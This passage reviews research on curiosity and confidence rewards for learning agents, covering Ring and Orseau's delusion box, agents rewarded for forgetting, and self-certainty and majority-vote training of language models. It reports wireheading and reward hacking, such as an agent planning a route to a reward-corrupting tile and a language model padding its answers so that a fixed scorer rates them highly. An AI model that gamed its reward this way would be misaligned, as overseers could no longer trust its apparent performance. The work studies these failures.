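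The grid of pictures shows what such a test might find. If the agent senses its position, the four possible moves from any cell away from the edges lead to four places it can tell apart. Its one-step empowerment is then two bits in both halves, so it has no reason to prefer either. If it senses only the pictures, its moves don't predict what it will see deep in the noisy half, so its empowerment there is zero. In the learnable half, it can be as high as two bits if the neighboring pictures differ. An agent that knew this would move to the learnable half and stay there, but it could keep its two bits by stepping back and forth among a few cells without visiting the rest.

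## Can an agent earn reward by making itself ignorant?

In the 2013 MIRI interview, Orseau argues that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". An agent that wants reward may find a way to tamper with whatever delivers it, but one that wants knowledge gains nothing by leaving itself a message, because it already knows what the message says. Orseau is not completely sure, but suspects that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal with this property. The argument depends on the agent remembering that it wrote the message.

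### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) presents the thought experiment behind this claim. A "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and its initial program passes everything through unchanged. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box. The box runs that program on the world's output, and the agent observes the result. The box stands for any shortcut a real agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

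Suppose the world behind the box contains three sealed coins. Ring and Orseau compare four agents.

- A reward-seeker programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does so at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.
- A goal-seeker succeeds when certain observations appear, and the box can produce them sooner than real work can.
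- A prediction-seeker programs the box to show a sequence it can predict.
- A knowledge-seeker has no use for the box. Coin results that it makes up give it zero bits of information, while the real coins give it three, and the box would hide them.

The reward-seeker only needs to overwrite the part of its observation that carries the reward, so it can still see the rest of the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker overwrite their entire observation and no longer receive any information about the world.

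Ring and Orseau offer arguments rather than full proofs. For the knowledge-seeker, they consider an idealized agent that plans with a true model of the world, and they conclude only that it will not use the box "consistently". They expect an agent that has to learn its model to behave much the same.

Aslanides demonstrated the reward-seeker's behavior in a simulated maze. One tile changed the agent so that every later observation came with the maximum reward. The agent searched for the dispenser as usual until the tile came within its six-step planning horizon, then went straight to it. After that, every action earned the same reward, so the agent had no reason to prefer one over another.

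One reply is to define the agent's goal over its model of the world instead of its raw observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues for this approach but notes that it requires an accurate model. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

The knowledge-seeker in this thought experiment is the early version, which Orseau conceded might watch a detuned television forever. He added in the interview that one could well call this "self-delusion". If the box's program could use a random number generator, the agent could feed itself fresh noise and never look at the coins. Orseau and colleagues' later agent would also ignore that box.

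### A fixed budget

An agent that remembers everything can expect only a limited amount of information gain over its lifetime, however it spreads out its learning. The chain rule of mutual information, which *CIG* applies to short plans, gives the limit. With θ again as the fixed facts about the world and s₁, s₂, … as the agent's observations,

I(θ; s₁ … s_T) = Σ I(θ; s_t | s₁ … s_{t−1}) ≤ H(θ)

Each term in the sum is the information one observation adds to what the agent has already seen, and H(θ) is the entropy of its initial beliefs. With ten sealed coins, the agent can earn at most ten bits in total.

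The limit applies to the agent's expected reward, so a single outcome can exceed it. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a sealed coin shows heads. Its budget is 0.47 bits, but if the coin shows tails, the KL version of information gain gives it 3.32 bits. The agent cannot plan on this, because it believes heads is nine times as likely, and heads would bring only 0.15 bits.

The limit also doesn't help when the budget is infinite, as it is for the agent that believed a fair coin's results came from an endless list written in advance.

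Other measures of belief change do not fix the expected total reward for learning a fact. In the four-bit example of Viteri and colleagues, rewarding the sum of the absolute changes in probability favored learning less. The effect can be much larger. A single look at a sealed coin changes both probabilities by 0.5, for a reward of 1. If the agent instead collects vague hints, each equally likely to move its belief up or down by one percentage point, it needs 2,500 hints on average to become certain. Each hint earns 0.02, so the expected total is 50. The agent learns the same fact but earns 50 times as much by staying unsure longer. With information gain, the expected total is one bit either way.

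### Erasing the memory

Suppose something wipes the agent's memory of the sealed coin after each look. The agent goes back to even odds, so the next look is as surprising and informative as the first. Every term in the chain rule depends on the agent still having its earlier observations. Without them, each look gives a full bit, and the sum has no limit.

The table shows the total reward in bits for ten looks.

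| Ten looks at the sealed coin | Prediction error | Information gain | Learning progress | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Memory wiped between looks | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The same, with each loss of knowledge subtracted | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the program detects each wipe and subtracts the bit the agent lost. This works for learning progress and for the entropy version of information gain. Prediction error has no term for lost knowledge, so the agent keeps all ten bits. The KL version of information gain can never be negative, so it cannot subtract anything. If a program treated a fall from 99% certainty to even odds as an ordinary change of belief, the KL version would even give the agent 2.33 bits for forgetting and another 0.92 for relearning the fact.

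Empowerment is zero in every row because the agent cannot influence the coin. Forgetting can also reduce an empowerment agent's reward. If the agent calculates empowerment from its beliefs and forgets the lamp switch's wiring after every press, it calculates zero each time. An agent that remembers the wiring would earn ten bits over ten presses.

Whether an agent would choose to forget depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it has a button that erases its memory of the coin. If it learns by trial and error, it can earn one bit of reward every two steps by alternately looking and erasing, and training will strengthen this habit. An ideal planner that judges each observation against its complete history would have no reason to press the button, because it already knows the coin shows heads and another look would add nothing to that history. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker is a planner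 of this kind, so Orseau's claim holds for it. The claim fails when a program calculates the reward from whatever the agent currently remembers and the agent learns to maximize it.

### Memories that the world can change

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring drop the assumption that an agent's memory is perfect. A real agent stores its memory somewhere in the world, so the world can alter it. They ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect such changes.

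An agent could sometimes detect a false memory, because any memory of an action it would never have taken must be false. But the world can also produce false memories that pass this check.

1. It lets the agent act normally for, say, ten steps.
2. It deletes the last five steps from the agent's memory and changes the final observation that remains.
3. It repeats the process.

After 1,000 steps, the agent remembers about 500 of them. It would have taken every action it remembers, so it finds nothing wrong with its memory. If the deleted steps include a look at the sealed coin, the agent can earn that one-bit reward again.

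A reliable clock would reveal the missing time, so the world would have to forge complete histories, which requires predicting what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that reward-seekers and prediction-seekers can become predictable enough for the world to deceive them indefinitely, but that the knowledge-seeker never does and so can be deceived only a limited number of times. They admit that this argument has a gap, because the world might find a systematic way to rewrite a history that still passes the check.

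In these examples the world does the erasing, and the agent doesn't control it. In the interview, Orseau gives the more ordinary example of a robot that loses its memory after a collision. If the robot earned reward for relearning its surroundings each time, trial-and-error training could teach it to collide with things.

### Networks that forget

Neural networks can lose knowledge even when the agent doesn't tamper with them. Training on new data changes a network's weights, which can destroy what it learned from older data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An agent rewarded for a network's errors may then earn reward again in places it has already explored.

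Hwang, Hong and colleagues measured this in RND in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023). Every episode of the Atari game Jamesbond begins with the same image. The agent sees this image repeatedly, so its reward for seeing it should fall toward zero, but the reward rose throughout training. Since the image and RND's target network stay the same, the rise suggests that the predictor was forgetting.

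The effect also appeared in a grid of 100 cells, where each cell's appearance was its own random list of numbers. The agent moved at random and could see the starting cell only at the start of an episode.

- When every episode lasted 200 steps, the prediction error for the starting cell kept falling.
- When the agent never returned to the start, the error rose.
- When each episode was ten steps longer than the last, the error rose as well, although the agent still saw the starting cell at the beginning of each one.

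The last case resembles Jamesbond, where the agent only moves forward. As the agent gets better at surviving, the predictor trains on more images before the first one appears again.

To measure the harm forgetting does, Hwang and colleagues switched to a reward they could control exactly. The agent earned 1/√N for an observation it had seen N times. Its task was to cross six rooms to reach a goal. With perfect counts, its average score reached 0.6 within ten million steps. When the program reduced every count by 0.05% per iteration, the agent did worse, and at 0.1% its score was close to zero.

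A 0.1% loss per iteration adds up. Even if the agent sees the same thing at every iteration, the count for that thing never exceeds 1,000. If the agent then stays away for about 6,900 iterations, the count falls to one, and the reward is as high as if the agent had seen the thing only once. The experiment shows that forgetting can ruin exploration, but the researchers imposed the forgetting.

The remedy keeps separate predictors for different parts of a game. With it, the reward for the first image of Jamesbond stayed roughly level after a short rise. The average score was 13,073, compared with 2,946 for RND and 3,061 for an agent without curiosity. The new method beat RND in eight of 16 games but did worse in Montezuma's Revenge. Each new predictor also starts with large errors, which provide fresh reward, so the higher scores may not come entirely from remembering better.

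Yang, Chiang and colleagues (*Never Forget*, 2019) report a similar problem with ICM in VizDoom. After about ten million steps, the agent's performance dropped sharply and its curiosity reward jumped. They conclude that the agent had forgotten where it had been and mistook familiar places for new ones. This is plausible, but they did not test the model's memory of particular places. They blame the model's limited capacity and the difficulty of predicting the next image. Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because their proposed replacement has fewer parameters than ICM and did not show the drop.

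### A memory with room for one coin

Limited capacity could keep an agent busy forever. Suppose there are two sealed coins, but the agent's model can store the result of only one. The agent looks at the first coin and earns one bit of reward. It looks at the second and earns another, but the new result overwrites the old one, so it can return to the first coin and earn another bit. Over ten looks it earns ten bits, while an agent with room for both results earns two.

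Subtracting losses would solve this only if the program measured them. If it measures learning progress only on the coin in front of the agent, it counts the knowledge the agent gains about that coin but not the knowledge it loses about the other. If it measured the error on both coins every time, the total would be one bit however long the agent went back and forth.

The γ-Progress reward of Kim and colleagues should penalize some of these losses, because it compares the current model with an average of its recent versions. When the agent returns to a place that the average still predicts well but the current model has forgotten, the reward is negative. But the average covers only about the last 2,000 updates. After a longer absence, both may have forgotten the place, and the agent then earns reward for relearning it without having been penalized for forgetting it.

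### Starting afresh on purpose

Some designers deliberately erase the record of what the agent has already seen. *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) divides a game's world into a grid and rewards the agent for entering new cells, but wipes the grid at the start of each game. Otherwise the agent might use up the reward for a hallway before it has found the key that makes the hallway useful. The method is also meant to counter catastrophic forgetting, which can leave an agent able to perform only its most recently learned skill.

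If the agent visits the same 20 cells in each of ten games, it earns reward for 200 new cells, though it has learned about only 20 cells. The repeated reward does little harm if training adds up rewards only within a single game, because the agent can't gain from the next game by ending this one. If training added up rewards across games, the agent could learn to lose quickly so that the same cells would count as new again.

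*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out a further problem with two rewards that reset in this way. Both judge novelty from the current observation alone, but when an observation shows only part of the world, novelty depends on the agent's history. A second room that looks exactly like the first will seem familiar even if the agent has never entered it.

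An agent rewarded for prediction error can also have a reason to avoid information. Suppose a lamp is on for half of each day, and the agent knows the timetable but not the time. If it looks at the lamp at random moments, each look has a surprisal of one bit. Checking a clock first would reduce this to zero, so the agent earns more reward by ignoring the clock. Information gain about lasting facts is zero in both cases, because the agent already knows the timetable.

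Forgetting becomes a disadvantage when the record of what an agent has explored is kept outside the agent. Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, had agents based on language models explore web applications. A step earned one point if it made the application run code that had not run before. The browser's software recorded which code had run and did not reset the record when the agent returned to the home page. The researchers warn that without a lasting record, an agent could collect reward by cycling through a few familiar states.

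The researchers' agent, which compressed its whole history instead of discarding parts of it, averaged 20.7 points over 50 steps in each of ten unfamiliar applications. Two agents that the researchers say pruned their histories averaged 8.4 and 5.9, and soon stopped finding anything new. The agents also differed in their underlying models and training, so memory may explain only part of the gap.

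### Rewarding attention to what is slipping away

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) uses absolute learning progress to send an agent back to skills it is losing. The agent controls a simulated robot arm and practises four skills: reaching a point, pushing a cube, picking it up and placing it, and stacking one cube on another.

In about one episode in ten, the agent tests itself. Its competence at a skill is its success rate over recent tests, and its learning progress LP is that rate minus the rate over the same number of tests before. It then chooses skill i for practice with probability

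p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LP(i)| / Σ |LP(j)|

where N is the number of skills and ε is the share of choices it makes at random. Suppose ε is 0.4, the success rate has risen by 0.3 for pushing and fallen by 0.2 for reaching, and the other two have not changed. The agent practises pushing 46% of the time and reaching 34%. If it ignored falling success rates, reaching would get only 10%.

In one run, the arm's success at picking and placing fell after about 80,000 episodes, apparently because it had been practising other things. The drop raised the absolute progress for that skill, and the agent went back to it. Colas and colleagues could not produce such forgetting on demand, so they tested recovery by shifting the agent's perception of one cube. The agent regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, while an agent that chose skills at random took 78,000. They did not compare the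 first agent with one that used ordinary, signed progress, so the experiment does not show how much the absolute value contributed.

The absolute value here decides only what the arm practises. The arm's own reward is 0 when it achieves its current goal and −1 when it does not, so it gains nothing by failing. If absolute progress were the reward itself, an agent that mastered a skill, lost it completely and mastered it again would earn 3, and each further cycle of losing and relearning the skill would add 2. With signed progress, it would earn 1 in total, however often it repeated the cycle.

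### Exposure, incentive and sabotage

In passive exposure, an agent earns more reward because its network forgets, even though it didn't seek ignorance. The rising reward in Jamesbond directly measures this effect, and the jump in curiosity in VizDoom is probably another case.

A training incentive exists when behavior that keeps the agent ignorant earns more reward than behavior that would inform it, whether or not the agent understands this. Experiments have shown this clearly with noise: agents learned to stay with a television or choose noisy measurements when they could have been learning elsewhere. The evidence for forgetting is weaker. Hwang and colleagues warn that forgetting may draw an agent back to places it has already explored, but the first image of Jamesbond appears in every game whatever the agent does, so seeing it again doesn't show that forgetting drew the agent back. None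 of these experiments gave an agent a way to erase its own memory and tested whether intrinsic reward taught the agent to use it.

To sabotage itself deliberately, an agent would have to foresee that losing knowledge would raise its reward, and act for that reason. None of these studies reports an agent doing this. The closest case is Aslanides's reward-seeker, which planned a route to the tile that corrupted its observations. But it was trying to maximize an ordinary reward, not to forget something so it could relearn it.

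## What happens when the reward is for certainty?

An agent rewarded for surprise can profit from forgetting. Reversing the sign removes that incentive, because the agent now loses reward whenever its forecast fails:

r = log₂ p(s′ | a)

In the world of four boxes, the agent now gets a reward of minus one bit for every flip of the fair coin, so the noise no longer attracts it. The first look at the sealed coin also gives minus one bit, and the lamp that is always on gives zero. Because the reward can never exceed zero, the agent does best by standing at the lamp and never finding out what the sealed coin shows. If it has to look at the sealed coin ten times, learning does help: its total reward is minus one bit if it learns from the first look and minus ten if it never learns. The formula therefore rewards the agent for knowing about things it can't avoid seeing and for avoiding everything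 else.

Other objectives reward confidence without checking the forecast against an outcome. Experiments with language models show that an agent can satisfy these objectives by being confident but wrong.

### The dark room

The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things act to keep their long-run surprise low. Critics object that the best way to do this would be to sit in a dark room forever. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who takes the limited appeal of such a life as evidence that perception and action must be for something more.

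Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes H[S], the entropy of the creature's states, from H[S | m], the long-run surprise of those states under the creature's own model m. A dark room reduces H[S]. But the model includes expectations that evolution or learning has built in, such as not being short of food or water. Most animals do not expect to spend their lives in a dark room, so they would find being stuck in one very surprising.

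Suppose an agent expects light 90% of the time. The penalty is then 3.32 bits for each look at a dark room and only 0.15 for each look at a lit one, so the agent leaves the dark room. But this works only if the agent never revises its expectation. If it counts what it sees, starting as though it had already seen nine lit rooms and one dark one, then after 90 looks at the dark room it expects darkness 91% of the time. The penalty is now 0.14 bits for darkness and 3.47 for light, so the agent has a reason to stay.

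An expectation that no amount of darkness can revise is really a preference. The reply answers the objection, but its answer depends on the prior, and a different prior gives a different answer. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* remarks that a bat might well expect the dark room. Kiefer writes that in computer models the built-in preferences work much like a hand-written reward function, although he adds that a separate list of preferences is not essential to the theory. A fixed preference for certain observations also shares a weakness with ordinary reward, because an agent could use a delusion box to show itself light.

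Active inference, the account of action that goes with the free energy principle, has a second way out of the dark room. In the version that Kiefer describes, the value of a plan is roughly

average of log₂ P(o) + expected information gain

where P(o) is how strongly the agent prefers to observe o. The second term can send the agent to look at the sealed coin. It is the information-gain reward under another name, so here too something other than low surprise gets the agent out of the room. Once the agent has learned what it can, only the preferences remain. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave their active-inference agents an equal preference for every state except running out of energy. The agents mostly stayed around one of the two food sources, as the empowerment agent did.

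Changing what the agent has to predict does not necessarily help. If it had to predict the result of every available action, not only the one it takes, it could not ignore the switch while standing at the lamp. But it could still jump into the pit that Orseau describes in the MIRI interview, where every action has the same result. It would then predict every result perfectly, but only because its actions no longer had the different results it was supposed to learn.

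### Worlds that do not stay still

Low surprise is a more useful goal when doing nothing leads to trouble. *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning; Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) tested an agent with this goal in such worlds.

1. At the start of an episode, the agent has a simple probability model with no data.
2. After each action, the agent receives the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the new state.
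3. The program adds that state to the data and refits the model.
4. The policy sees the model's current settings as well as the state, so it can learn to act in ways that will make later states more familiar.

The fourth step lets the agent accept surprise now in exchange for less surprise later. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot outside in changeable weather. Building a shelter takes it through unfamiliar states, but the inside of the shelter is then the same every day. In one of their test worlds, enemies chase the agent through a haunted house, and to reach a safe room it has to go through doors that are in new places each time.

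With no task reward, SMiRL agents learned to play Tetris, avoid fireballs in the game Doom, and keep a simulated humanoid robot from falling. In Tetris, blocks pile up in new arrangements unless the player clears them, so a tidy board is the most predictable one. When Berseth and colleagues added the SMiRL reward to the task reward, it sped up learning more than novelty rewards did. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) also added it to a task reward, with a weight of about 0.12, and reported steadier energy use in a simulation.

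Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in a static world the agent may find a trivial solution, such as staying where it is. To tell static worlds from unstable ones, they propose comparing the variety of states under three policies: one that avoids surprise, one that seeks it and one that acts at random. If acting at random leads to hardly more variety than avoiding surprise does, the world is stable, and the agent is likely to learn more by seeking novelty.

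Hugessen and colleagues later developed agents that switch between seeking and avoiding surprise. Switching can help an agent pick the sign that suits its world, but the reward still measures surprise either way. In the world of four boxes, the agent settles at the fair coin when it seeks surprise and at the lamp when it avoids it, and it has no particular reason to prefer the sealed coin in either case.

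SMiRL does have one safeguard against ignorance. For a given set of experiences, a poor model gives lower probabilities on average to what happens, which lowers the agent's reward. But the agent can still gain by seeing less. A robot that covered its own camera would get the same steady images, and the same high reward, as one that built a shelter.

### Rewarding a language model for being sure

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To train a model to reason, developers often have it attempt a problem several times and reward the attempts whose final answer matches a known solution. Obtaining known solutions is expensive, so since 2025 researchers have tried rewards that the model can compute without those solutions.

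Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use self-certainty. At each token, they measure the KL divergence from a uniform distribution U, which treats every token as equally likely, to the model's own forecast p. The reward is the average over the whole response:

r = average of KL(U ‖ p)

Similarly, token-level entropy rewards reward the model for low-entropy predictions. Majority-vote rewards use final answers instead. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

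None of these rewards depends on the correct answer. Suppose a sealed coin shows tails, but a model that considers only heads and tails favors heads. The table compares three rewards for confidence with the reward for low surprise, which the agent receives after seeing the coin.

| Probability given to heads | Low surprise | Low entropy | Self-certainty | Majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
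| 50% | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 90% | −3.32 | −0.47 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 99% | −6.64 | −0.08 | 2.33 | 0.99 |

The more certain the model is of the wrong answer, the lower its reward in the first column and the higher its reward in the other three. Those three rewards fail the check on total reward because the agent can raise its score just by becoming surer of a mistake.

In most of the agents described so far, separate training fits the world model to what happens, whatever the policy does. Here one network both chooses the words and supplies the probabilities that determine the reward. Training to raise the reward changes those probabilities directly, without checking them against any outcome.

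### Early gains and later collapse

These rewards work surprisingly well at first. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, rose from 67.3% to 79.2%, compared with 82.6% for the same model trained on the correct answers. Its score on a programming test rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the model trained on the correct mathematics answers scored 8.5%. But there was already a hint of trouble, because the model had scored slightly higher on GSM8K after only ten updates, at 81.1%, than it did at the end.

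*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same base model, training problems and reward, and followed the model for 80 updates. MATH500 is a set of 500 harder problems.

| Updates | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 64.9% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 77.8% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 75.6% |
| 60 | 49.6% | 70.1% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 67.0% |

On the harder test, the model ended up seven points worse than before training. With rewards based on entropy, its training collapsed within 40 updates. Self-certainty worked better for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, a model half the size that was already trained extensively on mathematics. Its MATH500 score rose from 53.2% to 67.0% over the 80 updates and was still rising at the end.

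Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a larger mathematics model by majority vote. Its accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked at about double that of the untrained model. On two of three training sets, it matched a model trained on correct answers. On the third and hardest, with about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. After the collapse, the model responded to every question with nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer.

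In 2026, He, Zuo and colleagues, in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five such rewards and varied the training settings. Nearly every combination eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The rewards failed in different ways:

- A reward for the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token multiplies in another number below one.
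- Rewards for low entropy led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.
- Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several models and subjects. Only a model trained on mathematics stayed stable under majority voting, and even that model collapsed after about 200 updates when rewarded for self-certainty.

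These cases show a harmful training incentive more clearly than the experiments on forgetting do, because the reward rose while the agents got worse at their task. It is less clear how much knowledge the models lost. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model trained by majority vote that reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave "0" as its final answer. It could apparently still do the mathematics, but had learned to give an answer that its other attempts would share.

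### How confidence rises while accuracy falls

Part of the early gain comes from learning the required answer format and has little to do with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 responses by correctness and format. Over the first 20 updates, the number of correct answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288, while the number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289. After 40 updates, the number correct in any format had dropped to 261.

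Zhang and colleagues link the decline to words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", which tend to come where the next token is uncertain. Rewarding confidence makes these words rarer. In one of their examples, the correct answer is −13x + 3. Before training, a small model found it but kept questioning it until it ran out of space. After 40 updates with an entropy reward, the model solved the problem cleanly. After 80, it added the x terms wrongly, got −5x + 3 and did not check.

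Under majority voting, each update raises the odds of whichever answer to a question is already most common, an effect He and colleagues call "rich-get-richer". Suppose a wrong answer starts at 60% and each update doubles its odds. Its probability rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, while the right answer falls from 40% to 8%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this kind of reward the likeliest answer's probability goes to 1, whether or not it is correct. He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using an entropy reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's first preference. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

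This can explain why accuracy rises, but not why it later falls below where it started. For example, a model might answer ten questions, each with two possible answers, A and B. A is right for five of them and B for the other five. On every question, the model gives one answer 60% of the time, and that answer is right for seven of the ten questions. The table shows the average majority-vote reward with three attempts.

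| Stage | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.76 | 54% |
| Always gives its first favorite | 1 | 70% |
| Answers A to everything | 1 | 50% |

Strengthening first preferences takes the model from the first row to the second but should take it no further. Something else has to move it to the third row, and the reward doesn't prevent this because it is the same in the second and third rows.

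Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the cause is a bias shared between questions. Some of a network's parameters affect mainly one question, while others push all answers in the same direction, for example toward a particular number. With N training questions, each question gets only 1/N of the training, so its own answer settles slowly, but every question updates the shared parameters. A small accidental bias toward one answer makes that answer win more votes, which strengthens the bias. This continues until the individual answers have settled enough to resist it. In Ding's model with three attempts per question, that happens when the favorite answers reach about 79%.

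More questions give the bias more time to grow. If p is the initial probability of the favorite answer and λ measures how strongly the shared parameters affect each question, then in Ding's simulations the model collapses when

λ² · N · ln(0.096 / F) > 2.6, where F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

F is the average push that one question gives to its own favorite answer. With λ = 0.1, a model that starts at 60% collapses if there are more than about 370 questions, and one that starts at 70% collapses if there are more than about 1,900.

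This fits an otherwise odd result from He and colleagues. Their model stayed stable when trained on 128 problems or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more, even with the same number of updates. Ding also tested the idea in a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, predictions based on the network's initial state were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time. The theory also doesn't cover every decline. Zhang and colleagues found that a model already trained to follow instructions, which started out more confident, fell from 63.6% to 49.6% on MATH500 when rewarded for self-certainty. That reward involves no voting, so the cause may be different.

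Training on wrong votes is not always harmful. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training strengthened those mistakes, yet the model improved on other tests. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without correct answers works.

### Does it help to keep the scorer fixed?

Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of computing self-certainty. Either the model being trained scored its own responses, or a fixed copy of the original model scored them. After about 100 updates, the model with the fixed scorer learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This text was easy for the scorer to predict, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. The model that scored itself did not do this, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the scorer prevents such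 exploitation. The later experiments show that updating the scorer does not prevent collapse in longer training.

Shafayat and colleagues found the opposite for majority voting. They had the original model vote on every question once, stored the winning answers and trained against them. Training stayed stable, and the model's performance was about equal to the peak reached with constantly updated votes.

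The difference is probably in what the model can still exploit. When a fixed scorer measures confidence over the whole text, the model can pad its response with anything predictable. Padding doesn't help when only the final answer is checked against a fixed list, and the model can't change that list by becoming more consistent. Some of the stored answers are still wrong, so in the ten-question example, a model that matched the list perfectly would be right 70% of the time. But if the list is split about evenly between A and B, answering A to everything would now earn only about half the reward.

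## Can a reward be tied to the world instead of the agent's beliefs?

Training a language model against a stored list of majority answers stayed stable because the model could not change the list by becoming more confident. An agent exploring an unfamiliar world rarely has such a list. It learns about the world only through its sensors and interprets their readings with its own model. Suppose one agent faces a lit lamp and another has a photograph of a lit lamp taped over its camera. If they have identical models and have seen identical images, they must compute identical rewards.

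Ideally, an agent's utility, the score it tries to maximise, would depend on the actual state of its environment, but Hibbard (2011) accepts in *Model-based Utility Functions* that no agent has access to that state. A reward that an agent computes for itself therefore can't be world-directed in the strict sense. It may still be world-directed in a weaker sense, if the agent can't increase its total reward by staying ignorant.

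### Rewarding changes in prediction error

One approach keeps prediction error but rewards the agent only when the error changes:

r = γ · Φ(after) − Φ(before)

Φ is called the potential and can be any measure of how desirable the agent's situation is. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding such a reward to a task doesn't change which policies are best, provided that Φ depends only on the current state. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, let Φ depend on everything the agent has observed so far, so that it can also measure what the agent has learned. (A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, treats that whole history as part of the agent's current state.)

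Suppose Φ is the agent's prediction error, which is zero in a quiet hallway and three bits in front of a television that switches at random between eight pictures. The agent turns to the television, watches for another step and turns away. The table gives the agent's rewards in bits.

| Step | Ordinary prediction error | Change in error, γ = 1 | Change in error, γ = 0.9 | The same, discounted to the start |
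|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns to the television | 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.70 |
| Keeps watching | 3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.27 |
| Turns away | 0 | −3 | −3 | −2.43 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | | 0 |

If the agent never turns away, it loses 0.3 bits at every later step, and its discounted total shrinks toward zero. But many tasks have short episodes. If the episode ends after three steps with the agent still watching, the total is 2.19 bits, because the agent never receives the negative reward for turning away. Without discounting, the total for any episode is the final error minus the starting error. This is learning progress with the sign reversed, so it rewards the agent for finishing wherever its model is worst.

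Lidayan and colleagues therefore warn against using raw prediction error as the potential in ordinary reinforcement learning. They consider it safe for meta-learning, where training searches for a good learning algorithm and evaluates each candidate over its whole lifetime.

A simple remedy is to convert intrinsic rewards into a form that provably leaves the best policies unchanged, as Forbes, Gupta and colleagues do in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the conversion in effect subtracts all the agent's accumulated intrinsic reward at the last step of the episode. In the 2024 paper's experiments in two small test worlds, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a poor policy and could speed up training.

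A reward that cancels out can still help, because the agent receives it before it has learned what its actions lead to. The reward can steer early exploration and then stop mattering. But *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) guarantees only that an agent can't exploit the reward once it has converged to an optimal policy, so an agent in training may still waste time at the television.

Lidayan and colleagues object that subtracting all of the intrinsic reward makes little sense when the reward represents information, since what the agent learned is still useful in the next episode. Subtracting it all is also a problem for agents without an extrinsic reward, because every policy then has the same total and the agent gains no more by learning than by staying ignorant.

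### A record that can only rise

Lidayan and colleagues propose a potential that never falls and has an upper limit. It must therefore eventually almost stop rising, after which it can add very little to any policy's total reward. They prove that the policy with the highest combined reward then comes as close as desired to the best one for the task, though the proof doesn't establish how long this takes.

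The idea was tested on a simulated car that has to get out of a valley. The car's engine is too weak to drive it straight up to the goal, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The agent loses a point at every step until the car reaches the goal.

- When the agent also received a reward for its current distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting that reward.
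- When that distance was the potential, the agent was no longer drawn away from the goal, but it learned no faster than without the extra reward.
- When the potential was a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far, it learned to reach the goal sooner.

A record of the agent's best knowledge so far would solve part of the problem with erased memory. Information gain gives an agent ten bits for ten looks at the sealed coin if something wipes its memory after each one. If the potential is instead the agent's best score so far at predicting the coin, it rises by one bit after the first look and never rises again, so forgetting and relearning earn nothing more. The record has to survive the wipe, so the program must keep it outside the agent's memory. Because the record never falls, the agent also loses no reward by forgetting.

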